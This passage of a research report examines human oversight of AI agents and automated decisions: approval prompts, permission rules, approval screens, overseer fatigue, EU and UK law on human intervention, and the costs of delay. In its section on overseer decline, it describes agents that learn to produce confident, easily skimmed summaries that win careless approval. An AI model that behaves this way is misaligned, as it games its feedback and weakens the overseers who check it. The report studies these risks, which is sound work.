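| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than those asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable once Yan allowed for the number of comparisons. Writing the rules took most of the time saved by avoiding requests, although the saving would grow over a longer period.

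The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 did so because the person approved them when asked. No necessary action in the simulated day involved reading private information, so choosing "never" for it would not have blocked anything needed, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there too. They had good reason to keep the choice open, since they could not know in advance what requests would come.

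It is unclear why they then approved so many requests. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, but the study did not test this, and the rules also affected which requests they saw. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so asking users whether they felt in charge would not have revealed the difference in protection.

People may also want actions they did not request. Nearly everyone in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the study counted as a failure to block. No real money or messages were at stake. The experiment is stronger evidence that people avoid committing to broad rules than that rules cannot protect them. A rule for one recipient or amount might be easier to settle in advance, and Yan suggests that the software could propose such rules based on a user's repeated answers.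 Salerno and colleagues give a reason for caution, because repeated approval may express fatigue rather than preference. A permanent rule based on those answers could keep approving actions the user does not want.

### Requests that show what an action completes

A request can be hard to judge, even when read closely, because the danger lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

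A screen designed for the study puts the original instruction at the top, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect in one place, for example that the file contains raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reader can open the recorded steps behind that statement. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

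| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

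Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the top row and the bottom row. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The log and the consequence screen contained the same information, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 points in favour of the consequence screen (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). With only 20 people per screen, the study is too small to establish that organising the facts helps, though it seems likely. People also decided somewhat faster with the consequence screen than with the log.

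Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen. A one-sentence summary may leave out the steps that matter. It can also be wrong. The researchers made sure the summaries in the experiment were correct, but when they tested the software meant to produce them, it recognised 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary might miss most of the other 13.

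These results contrast with the trial in which doctors saw a patient's potassium level beside a drug alert and followed the alert no more often. One difference is that half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to keep reading than a user who meets one unsafe request in a thousand. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

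The better screen also takes longer to read, adding about 17 seconds per decision compared with a short description, or 28 minutes over 100 requests. Few people would put up with that for routine commands, so the screen suits a small number of serious decisions, which have to be selected some other way.

### Does the work wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", an effect that goes beyond the fatigue of a single session. An overseer needs to know the work well, keep track of what the agent is doing and question what it proposes. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and an agent takes that work away. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare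 occasions when it needs help.

They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether users approve the result. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If that approval counts as success in training, agents will learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval even easier.

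This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of people who write or program with AI, and developers' accounts of losing touch with their code. None of the experiments above measured skill, and the feedback loop, though plausible, is still a prediction. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session must mostly reflect changes in attention or in who was clicking, because people don't lose the ability to read a command that quickly. The distinction affects the remedy, because a break can restore attention but not knowledge that a person has lost or never acquired.

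The paper's remedies are worth trying even if part of its argument is wrong. It recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between jobs, and sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. It also proposes planting known errors among the requests to see whether overseers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims and learn how its reviewers' accuracy changes over a day or a year. The paper notes that managers could misuse such tests as workplace surveillance.

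Supporters of automated checks reply that approving harmless commands is a poor way to maintain people's judgement, and that removing this work lets them focus on decisions that need attention. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves each action by hand reads about 1,000 requests for each dangerous one, which takes four and a half hours at 16.3 seconds per request. If an automated check with the error rates that Anthropic measured on real actions instead sent the user only the actions it would block, the user would get about five requests per 1,000 actions, roughly one in six of them dangerous. The user could read all five on the slower consequence screen in less than three minutes.

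Some users seem to save their attention for serious cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent's comments go out to colleagues. Both are customer stories that Anthropic chose to publish. But the Nuro engineer also usually runs three or four agents at once and looks in when necessary, so people can use the attention they save to supervise more agents rather than to supervise each one better.

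Yan's second group is a small test of whether filtering out harmless requests frees people's attention for the rest. The model had already removed eight harmless actions, so seven of the ten requests that reached each person were for something they had not asked for. They spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the group asked to approve every action, yet they blocked no more. Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so there may have been little attention to free. The requests also did not explain why the model had referred them. Combining a filter with a screen like the one Hossain and colleagues designed might do better, but neither study tried it.

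Overseers face their hardest decisions when an automated check can't resolve a case, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. After three blocked actions in a row, a Claude Code user who may have been doing something else for an hour has to work out what the agent was attempting and whether to allow it. The user may also be the only one who can answer. Wang and colleagues point out that some requests are ambiguous because the user never stated a fact, such as whose job the agent should cancel, and no model can recover a fact that is missing from everything it has seen. The approval request should therefore show the original instruction, what the agent tried and why the actions were blocked, so that the user does not have to reconstruct an hour's work before answering.

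## What the law requires of human intervention

An employee who approves every case unread may satisfy the employer's procedure, but the law may treat the decisions as fully automated. In the EU, both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act deal with human intervention, but at different points in the process. The UK inherited the GDPR and has since rewritten the relevant part. None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, so whether a quick review is enough depends on what the reviewer has to do.

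### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

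A human can therefore intervene before or after the decision. If an employee takes a real part beforehand, as at a well-run approval gate, Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the person affected may be able to ask for a review afterwards, but may not get one without asking.

EU regulators' guidelines, first adopted in 2017, require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, so a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve" at the end. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

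In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human review, temporarily in some cases and permanently in others. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, accounts were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said that the deactivation decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has appealed.

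A driver loses income from the first day of a temporary suspension, though the company might regard it as a harmless hold while somebody investigates. If the Dutch decision survives the appeal, companies will sometimes need a person to review the case before the suspension as well as before the final decision. They could reduce the resulting delay by choosing a milder measure, such as holding back one disputed fare instead of suspending the account.

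Regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission has proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies in late 2026.

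### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and watch for problems. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

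Article 14 sets out what the overseer must be able to do, but for most systems it does not require anyone to check each decision. A person on the loop can satisfy it, and because it covers reversing an output as well as overriding one, part of the oversight can happen after the decision. The article sets no response time. The word "effectively" gives some basis for arguing that an overseer who always acts too late does not count, but how much time the overseer needs is unsettled.

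The duties are also proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves much to judgement. The developer builds some measures into the system and specifies others for the organisation that uses it. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) also requires this organisation to ensure its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

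Article 14 requires human approval before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, but a suspect may also leave while the second person is checking. The article doesn't specify whether delay alone can make the check disproportionate. The exception removes only the two-person requirement.

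None of this binds high-risk systems yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval of the amendments in June. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to the wording of Article 14, so organisations know what they will have to do but not how strictly regulators will apply it.

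### The UK's 2025 Act and the regulator's draft

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now make significant automated decisions about people if they inform those affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if a decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

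A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase, but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement and on "how and when" organisations must provide the safeguards.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision with a hold window that nobody used would therefore not count as entirely automated. Police forces can set aside the ordinary safeguards for reasons such as public security, but then a person must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable".

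For everyone else, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the fullest account of meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published it as a draft in March. A reviewer should have real influence over the outcome, authority to change it and suitable training, and should consider the data and factors behind it. These conditions apply to every decision, so decisions that spot checks miss are still automated. The reviewer must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it.

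On this reading, the expiry of a hold window does not exempt a decision from the rules unless someone assessed the case. This treats silence more strictly than the EU's tacit authorisation of service businesses does.

The draft calls a review after the decision "human intervention", to distinguish it from the "human involvement" before it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires organisations to act on a request for this review without undue delay and within a month. They can take two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several. A random audit does not satisfy this duty, because the affected person must be able to start the review.

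Some organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as automated. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers told the regulator that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. Such employers may be unknowingly breaking the law because they see no need to provide the safeguards required for automated decisions.

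The guidance is still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. On 13 November, the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a later statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

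### A refused benefit claim

Suppose the software in the invented benefits office refuses a claim because it estimates that the claimant's income is too high. The case is not flagged, so the refusal letter goes out before anyone reads the file.

| Rules | When a person must act | Deadline | Does the refusal stand meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the refusal, unless a law authorises automated refusals; then as that law provides | None in Article 22 | Article 22 doesn't say |
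| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | No set moment, but an overseer must be able to override or reverse the refusal | None | Article 14 doesn't say |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | After the refusal, if the claimant asks | One month, or three in some cases, under the draft guidance | Neither the Act nor the draft says |

In the EU, a benefits office would probably need a national law that authorises automated refusals, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who needs the money can hardly consent freely. Without such a law, a reviewer has to assess the claim before the office refuses it. If the law exists, the claimant's right to human intervention depends largely on the safeguards it contains, because Article 22 of the GDPR spells out that right only for decisions based on contract or consent.

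In the UK, a benefits office can send a refusal automatically, provided it explains the decision and tells the claimant how to challenge it. A claim for a disability benefit would also use health data, so the office would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. If a reviewer had properly assessed the claim before the letter went out, these safeguards would not apply, and the claimant would have to use the ordinary benefit appeals process.

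Other law, such as national rules on appeals, mostly determines whether a refusal stays in effect during a review. Suspending the refusal would help a claimant whose existing payment had been stopped, but a new claimant would still receive no payment and would need a quick answer or a provisional payment.

The one-month limit is slow for a claimant with no money for food. In the invented office, each day's wait causes such a claimant 50 units of harm, so a 30-day review that meets the deadline causes 1,500. Holding the decision for one day to check it before refusing the claim would have caused 50. Because the rules allow the longer wait, an office that wants to protect these claimants has to set its own shorter deadline.

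### The Supervisor's checklist

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in May 2026, comes closer to addressing the practical side of delay. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance, so an organisation's answers do not settle whether it complies with the law.

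The listed measures include a maximum workload for each shift, cool-down periods after demanding decisions and no other tasks during oversight work. A workload limit protects the reviewer's attention, but it does not settle what happens to the cases above it. If an office limits its reviewer to 65 checks per shift and 80 cases arrive, the other 15 have to wait, go ahead unchecked or go to someone else. The office therefore also needs a reserve reviewer and a rule for what happens when no reviewer responds.

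The checklist also includes measuring operators' average reaction time. An average can hide a few very long waits, and a low one may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the cases. The measure is more useful alongside another checklist item, planting simulated errors and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. The office should also measure queue time and reading time separately, since improving one can make the other worse.

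Easily reached override buttons save time and have few drawbacks. The checklist's "stop-the-line" authority is more drastic, because it lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. It suits a fault that might affect any claim. For a narrower fault, such as the error in one employer's payroll records, operators need a way to hold only the affected cases.

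The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate for sampling decision logs. In the office, that would mean checking 100 decisions a day, which would take ten hours, more than one reviewer can do in a shift. Because sampling happens after the decision, it would not delay any claimant, but the EDPS warned in its 2025 analysis that it may also find harm too late. The checklist recommends including both positive and negative outcomes, which would help the office find claimants who were wrongly refused but never complained.

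The most expensive item is having more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. Every benefit decision has a legal effect, so checking each one twice would take 200 hours a day, the work of 25 full-time reviewers. Limiting the second check to the 65 flagged cases would cost only 325 units. If the second reviewer caught 80% of the errors the first one missed, this would avert another 1,280 units of harm. The second check would break even if the reviewer caught about 20% of those errors. The two reviewers can work at the same time, so the second check need not make the claimant wait longer.

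### Does frequent intervention mean a system is unfit?

According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until the risks have been dealt with. The UK regulator's draft treats regular reversals after complaints only as a possible sign of a problem.

Whether human intervention is "frequent" depends on what it is measured against. Reviewers in the invented office correct about 13 decisions a day, which is one in five of the cases they see but only 1.3% of all decisions. Toyota's workers pull the andon cord nearly three times per car, if the higher published count is right, yet few people would call the assembly line unfit for use. The EDPS itself recommended in 2025 that a welfare system refer unclear cases to a person. A system that does this well will involve people often, so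 the EDPS presumably did not mean to condemn it.

Counting interventions can also rank two systems wrongly. The office's software makes 20 wrong decisions a day, and about 7 take effect after review. Suppose a rival system makes 100 wrong decisions a day but flags them all for review, and reviewers correct 95% of them. Reviewers would intervene 95 times a day instead of about 13, but only 5 wrong decisions would take effect.

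But the rival system depends far more on its reviewers. If they tired and caught only 17% of the errors they saw, as the testers did early in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 83 wrong decisions a day would take effect, compared with about 17 under the office's present system. This part of the EDPS's claim is sound. An organisation should judge a system by the harm that remains when its overseers perform as they do on a busy day, and should not deploy one that is acceptable only if they are nearly perfect.

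Making a low intervention count a target could do harm by giving managers a reason to discourage overrides. In Poland's employment service, local managers discouraged them because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Other managers would have the same motive if their offices could lose the software because of frequent overrides.

### A reviewer with seconds per case

If one reviewer had to approve all 1,000 of the office's decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision would get about 29 seconds. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act makes that unlawful in itself. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, says that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". That wording could support both a claimant's need for quick payment and a reviewer's need for time to read.

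The UK draft gives the best available answer because it specifies what a reviewer must consider. If reading a claim properly takes six minutes, a reviewer with 29 seconds cannot have considered the relevant data, whatever their formal authority. Simpler tasks may take much less time. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows an offence. A few seconds might be enough for the first but probably not for the second.

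The time spent per case is therefore strong evidence only when someone knows how long the task takes. Frequent agreement with the software is weaker evidence that reviewers approve everything than it looks. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. In the benefits office, a careful reviewer who read every claim and corrected 80% of the errors would agree with the software even more often, in 98.4% of cases. Planting errors in the claims would distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything.

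UK ministers could settle part of the question by regulation, and the courts may settle more of it in the EU. Until then, an office with one reviewer is safer treating unflagged decisions as automated and providing the safeguards than having the reviewer rush through 1,000 approvals. The reviewer can then spend the day on about 80 proper checks of flagged cases and claimants' requests. The UK rules generally allow this for claims without sensitive data, but an EU office would first need a law that authorises it.

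## When does oversight become a brake on action?

EU and UK law governs when a person must be able to step in, but it doesn't settle whether waiting for that person does more good than harm. Critics of checks that delay action mainly argue that delay also harms people, that machines make decisions faster than anyone can review them, that a check in name only can be worse than none, and that a reviewer may turn good decisions into bad ones.

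### Delay does harm too

While a decision is held for review, any harm it would end continues. Anyone who imposes a check should therefore have to justify it, just as they would have to justify acting without one.

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) argues that required procedures slow down US federal agencies, which must complete many legally mandated steps before they can issue a rule. Agency managers oversee several projects at once, so each step has to wait until a manager has time for it. These delays add up, even when each step looks reasonable on its own. Delay also gives a rule's opponents time to organise, and an election may replace the officials who supported it.

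One step is review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's executive office. About four dozen employees there review between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. They are supposed to finish each review within 90 or 120 days, but some have taken years. Cass Sunstein, who ran the office under President Obama, argues that apparent delay usually reflects a judgement that important points need more discussion. Bagley answers that it is still delay. The office can reject a rule but has little capacity to prompt one, so it puts little pressure on an agency that does nothing.

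The size of the harm is uncertain. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted several decades of federal rules and found that agencies issued many, and fairly quickly. Bagley objects that most were everyday rules, and that an agency worried about lawsuits may issue several weak rules in place of a strong one. Both objections are plausible, but nobody can count the rules that agencies gave up on. A benefits office can measure delay more easily, because it has a list of everyone who is waiting.

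The invented office also shows the effect of repeated checks. Suppose it sends the 65 flagged decisions through several reviewers in turn, each of whom adds a day and corrects 80% of the remaining errors.

| Check | Wrong decisions still present | Harm averted | Cost of checking and waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 6,400 | 975 | 5,425 |
| Second | 3.2 | 1,280 | 975 | 305 |
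| Third | 0.64 | 256 | 975 | −719 |

The third reviewer is as good as the first, and a manager who evaluated the third check on its own would expect a gain of 5,425 units. That check does more harm than good only because of the checks before it. Real reviewers would probably miss some of the same errors, which would make the later checks even less useful.

The best reply is that a rare, irreversible harm can outweigh many small delays. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would do catastrophic harm, and nobody can identify it in advance. Holding and checking all 10,000 for a day does 150,000 units of harm. If reviewers catch 80% of catastrophic decisions, the check is worthwhile when the catastrophe would do more than 187,500 units of harm, the equivalent of 375 ordinary wrong decisions. A death could easily exceed that threshold, and the calculation leaves out the ordinary errors that reviewers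 would also catch.

But the reply depends on reviewers noticing the catastrophe. If they caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the threshold would rise to 3 million units. The reply also seldom justifies holding every decision. If only 200 of the 10,000 could go so badly wrong, the loss from holding just those 200 is 3,000 units, and the threshold falls to 3,750. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as it might have done to the patients in Philadelphia who waited days for an antibiotic.

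### Too fast for a person to judge

The argument from speed is that software produces decisions faster than people can evaluate them, and that an organisation that automated to save time is unlikely to hire enough reviewers to keep up. Either decisions wait for review, which wastes the software's speed, or reviewers approve them without judging them, which defeats the purpose of review.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept in *Humans in the Loop* that people and software can complement each other, with software settling easy cases so that people have time for hard ones. But they argue that a careless combination can have the weaknesses of both, because people slow the software down and its speed prevents them from making informed decisions. LexBlog's *AI security: a human in the loop is essential, it's not enough* (2026) explains how an organisation can move from delay to inadequate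 review. As the system grows, the reviewer becomes a bottleneck, so the organisation reduces review, sometimes informally, and scrutiny fades as trust increases. The software company that He and colleagues followed similarly kept up its output by letting more code through without human review.

Human oversight and speed conflict only if a person has to judge every decision as the software makes it. A reviewer can often check a few flagged cases, approve a plan, set a temporary rule for one type of case, or read draft decisions before the evening's payments go out. The conflict is much harder to avoid when decisions need individual human judgement and cannot wait for it.

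When a decision requires human judgement, it matters who sets the pace. An incoming missile's speed largely determines how long a Patriot crew has to decide, and no army policy can lengthen that time. But a benefits office chooses how many claims its software decides in a day. If the software is too fast for the judgement a decision requires, the office can slow it down or use it for something else. LexBlog makes a similar point about legal practice, where people will continue to expect human judgement because accountability, context and ethical reasoning matter. If a law firm's software can draft 100 briefs a day but its lawyers can properly read only ten, the firm should file only ten.

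Competition makes this harder, because a firm that slows down alone may lose business to a faster rival. A rule that applies to every firm avoids the problem. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a person to approve individual trades, which would reduce both the risks of high-frequency trading and its advantage over slower trading.

Limiting a system's use also causes delay. If the law firm files only ten briefs, the other 90 clients have to wait or go elsewhere, and some may end up with no lawyer at all. Speed is therefore a good reason to limit a system when its unchecked decisions would do more harm than having fewer decisions, but not when those decisions are usually right and easy to correct.

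### Friction that does some good

Some delays are useful in themselves. Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* collects examples of computer systems that their designers deliberately made slower or more wasteful than necessary to protect values such as fairness or trust. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends every electronic order through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a metal box. The trip takes 350 millionths of a second and is meant to make the market fairer by countering high-frequency traders. Those traders say that IEX is the one acting unfairly.

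An iPhone similarly locks its user out after a wrong passcode, for longer with each further mistake. Ohm and Frankle observe that such designs tend to separate good conduct from bad. Suppose a simpler lock has a four-digit code and a one-minute wait after each wrong guess. An owner who mistypes once loses a minute, but a thief who has to try all 10,000 codes needs about a week. The delay is useful because nearly all of it falls on the thief.

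Neither delay involves a person's judgement, so these examples don't show that human review is worth waiting for. They suggest that when only the delay matters, a timer is better than a reviewer because it is cheaper and doesn't get tired.

A stronger case for human friction is that it gives people time to think. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's argument that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure may be necessary because silences and pauses make room for a judge's discretion. A court that removed them to save time could lose something it had not recognised as valuable. This is plausible for a judge weighing a difficult sentence, but the argument is theoretical, and Koulu reports no measurement of the effect.

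A pause helps only if somebody uses it to think. A claim that spends two hours in a queue before a six-minute check gets only six minutes of thought. Requiring a response doesn't guarantee thought either. Doctors who had to answer an alert about warfarin and painkillers cancelled the order no more often than doctors who could ignore the alert. An organisation that defends a delay as useful should be able to say whose conduct it deters or who is thinking during it. A day's wait for all 1,000 claimants in the invented office meets neither condition, because honest claimants wait as long as anyone else and most files sit unread for nearly all of that day.

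### When the check is empty

Critics who consider ineffective human review worse than none usually argue that many reviewers cannot reliably catch a system's faults. In their view, the public, the courts and the organisation still treat the reviewer as a safeguard, so they examine the system less closely. When it fails, they blame the reviewer, and the people who could have fixed it escape responsibility.

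*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and concluded that they rested on little evidence that people can provide the oversight required. In one example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they also used their own discretion. The court then upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, its accuracy matters whether or not a judge is present.

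Koulu warns that oversight could become an "empty procedural shell". Lawmakers like oversight because it fits existing institutions and is easy to verify, since a computer log can prove that somebody pressed the button, though not that they considered the case. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling objects that people sometimes use AI policy terms, including "human in the loop", to mislead.

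### Who gets the blame

M.C. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. According to Crootof and colleagues, this also protects the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, who may have been better able to prevent the accident.

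In 2017, the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer, collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards and let one helmsman take over the steering from another without either realising it. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

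Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green points out that the chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have prevented this arrest by comparing the photographs properly, so some of the blame was fair. But detectives who received 24 wrong matches for every right one would have had to reject almost everything the system gave them, and only the department's leaders could decide to stop using it.

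Crootof and colleagues offer a reasonable way to divide responsibility. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. The Detroit detective apparently had most of these, while the McCain's captain lacked vital information. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a more recent computer science paper, reaches a similar view. It classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail and finds that the causes are often outside the person's control. It recommends that the law recognise these differences when assigning responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating".

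### Is an empty check worse than none?

These cases show that organisations misplace blame. To show that an empty check is worse than none, critics would also need evidence that organisations take more care when they have no reviewer to reassure them. Michigan's experience is a reason for doubt, because the absence of a reviewer evidently did not make the state's unemployment agency careful. The agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, treated silence as grounds to proceed, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these fully automated accusations to be wrong.

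When a person reviewed the case, 44% of the accusations were wrong. That is a terrible rate, but it suggests that the reviewers stopped many wrong accusations, because only 7 of every 100 automated accusations were right. If the reviewers started with the same mix of cases and kept all 7 correct accusations, a 44% error rate means that they let through only 5 or 6 wrong ones and stopped the other 87 or so. This is only a rough guide, since the cases they saw may well have been different.

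Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Green's concern applies to that promise, because if the new reviewers did no better than the old ones, the state could say that a person had reviewed every case while 44% of its accusations were still false. The agency's main fault was using such a poor system, and a human check should not have been enough to excuse it.

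### Someone who can answer

Even a reviewer who corrects few errors may give people something they are owed. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can understand them, give reasons and change the result. Koulu cites psychological research in which whether people felt heard depended on the chance to speak their mind, and not necessarily on written reasons. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the data had been gathered mattered far more.

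This reply justifies giving claimants human contact, but it does not justify a check by a clerk who can only repeat what is on the screen and cannot change the outcome. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that the people affected cannot influence the quality of their reviewer, who may be poorly qualified, biased or too trusting of the software. Levitina therefore wants organisations to set standards for reviewers and to assess both the reviewers and the software.

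The reply also doesn't require every decision to wait. A claimant whose benefit is approved in full rarely needs to talk to anyone, and Koulu accepts that many routine official decisions already involve no real encounter or discretion. The office could send approvals at once and give anyone it refuses a named person to call.

Green objects that a right to complain afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it, and a remedy may come slowly. The problem was serious in the MIDAS case, where many of the accused never saw the questionnaire. It is therefore safer to reach people before taking money away from them, and to treat silence as a sign that the message may not have arrived.

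### Reviewers who are worse than the system

Organisations often adopt software because it makes better predictions than their staff. Critics argue that if those staff can overrule it, they will replace better judgements with worse ones. Green reviews a large body of research in which people often rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. Explanations of the software's reasoning did not help, and sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

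Overriding the software isn't necessarily an error. A judge has to weigh considerations that a risk score leaves out, and so may have good reason to detain someone with a low score. Racial differences in detention among defendants with the same score are harder to defend. The evidence on overrides is mixed, however. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect and abuse.

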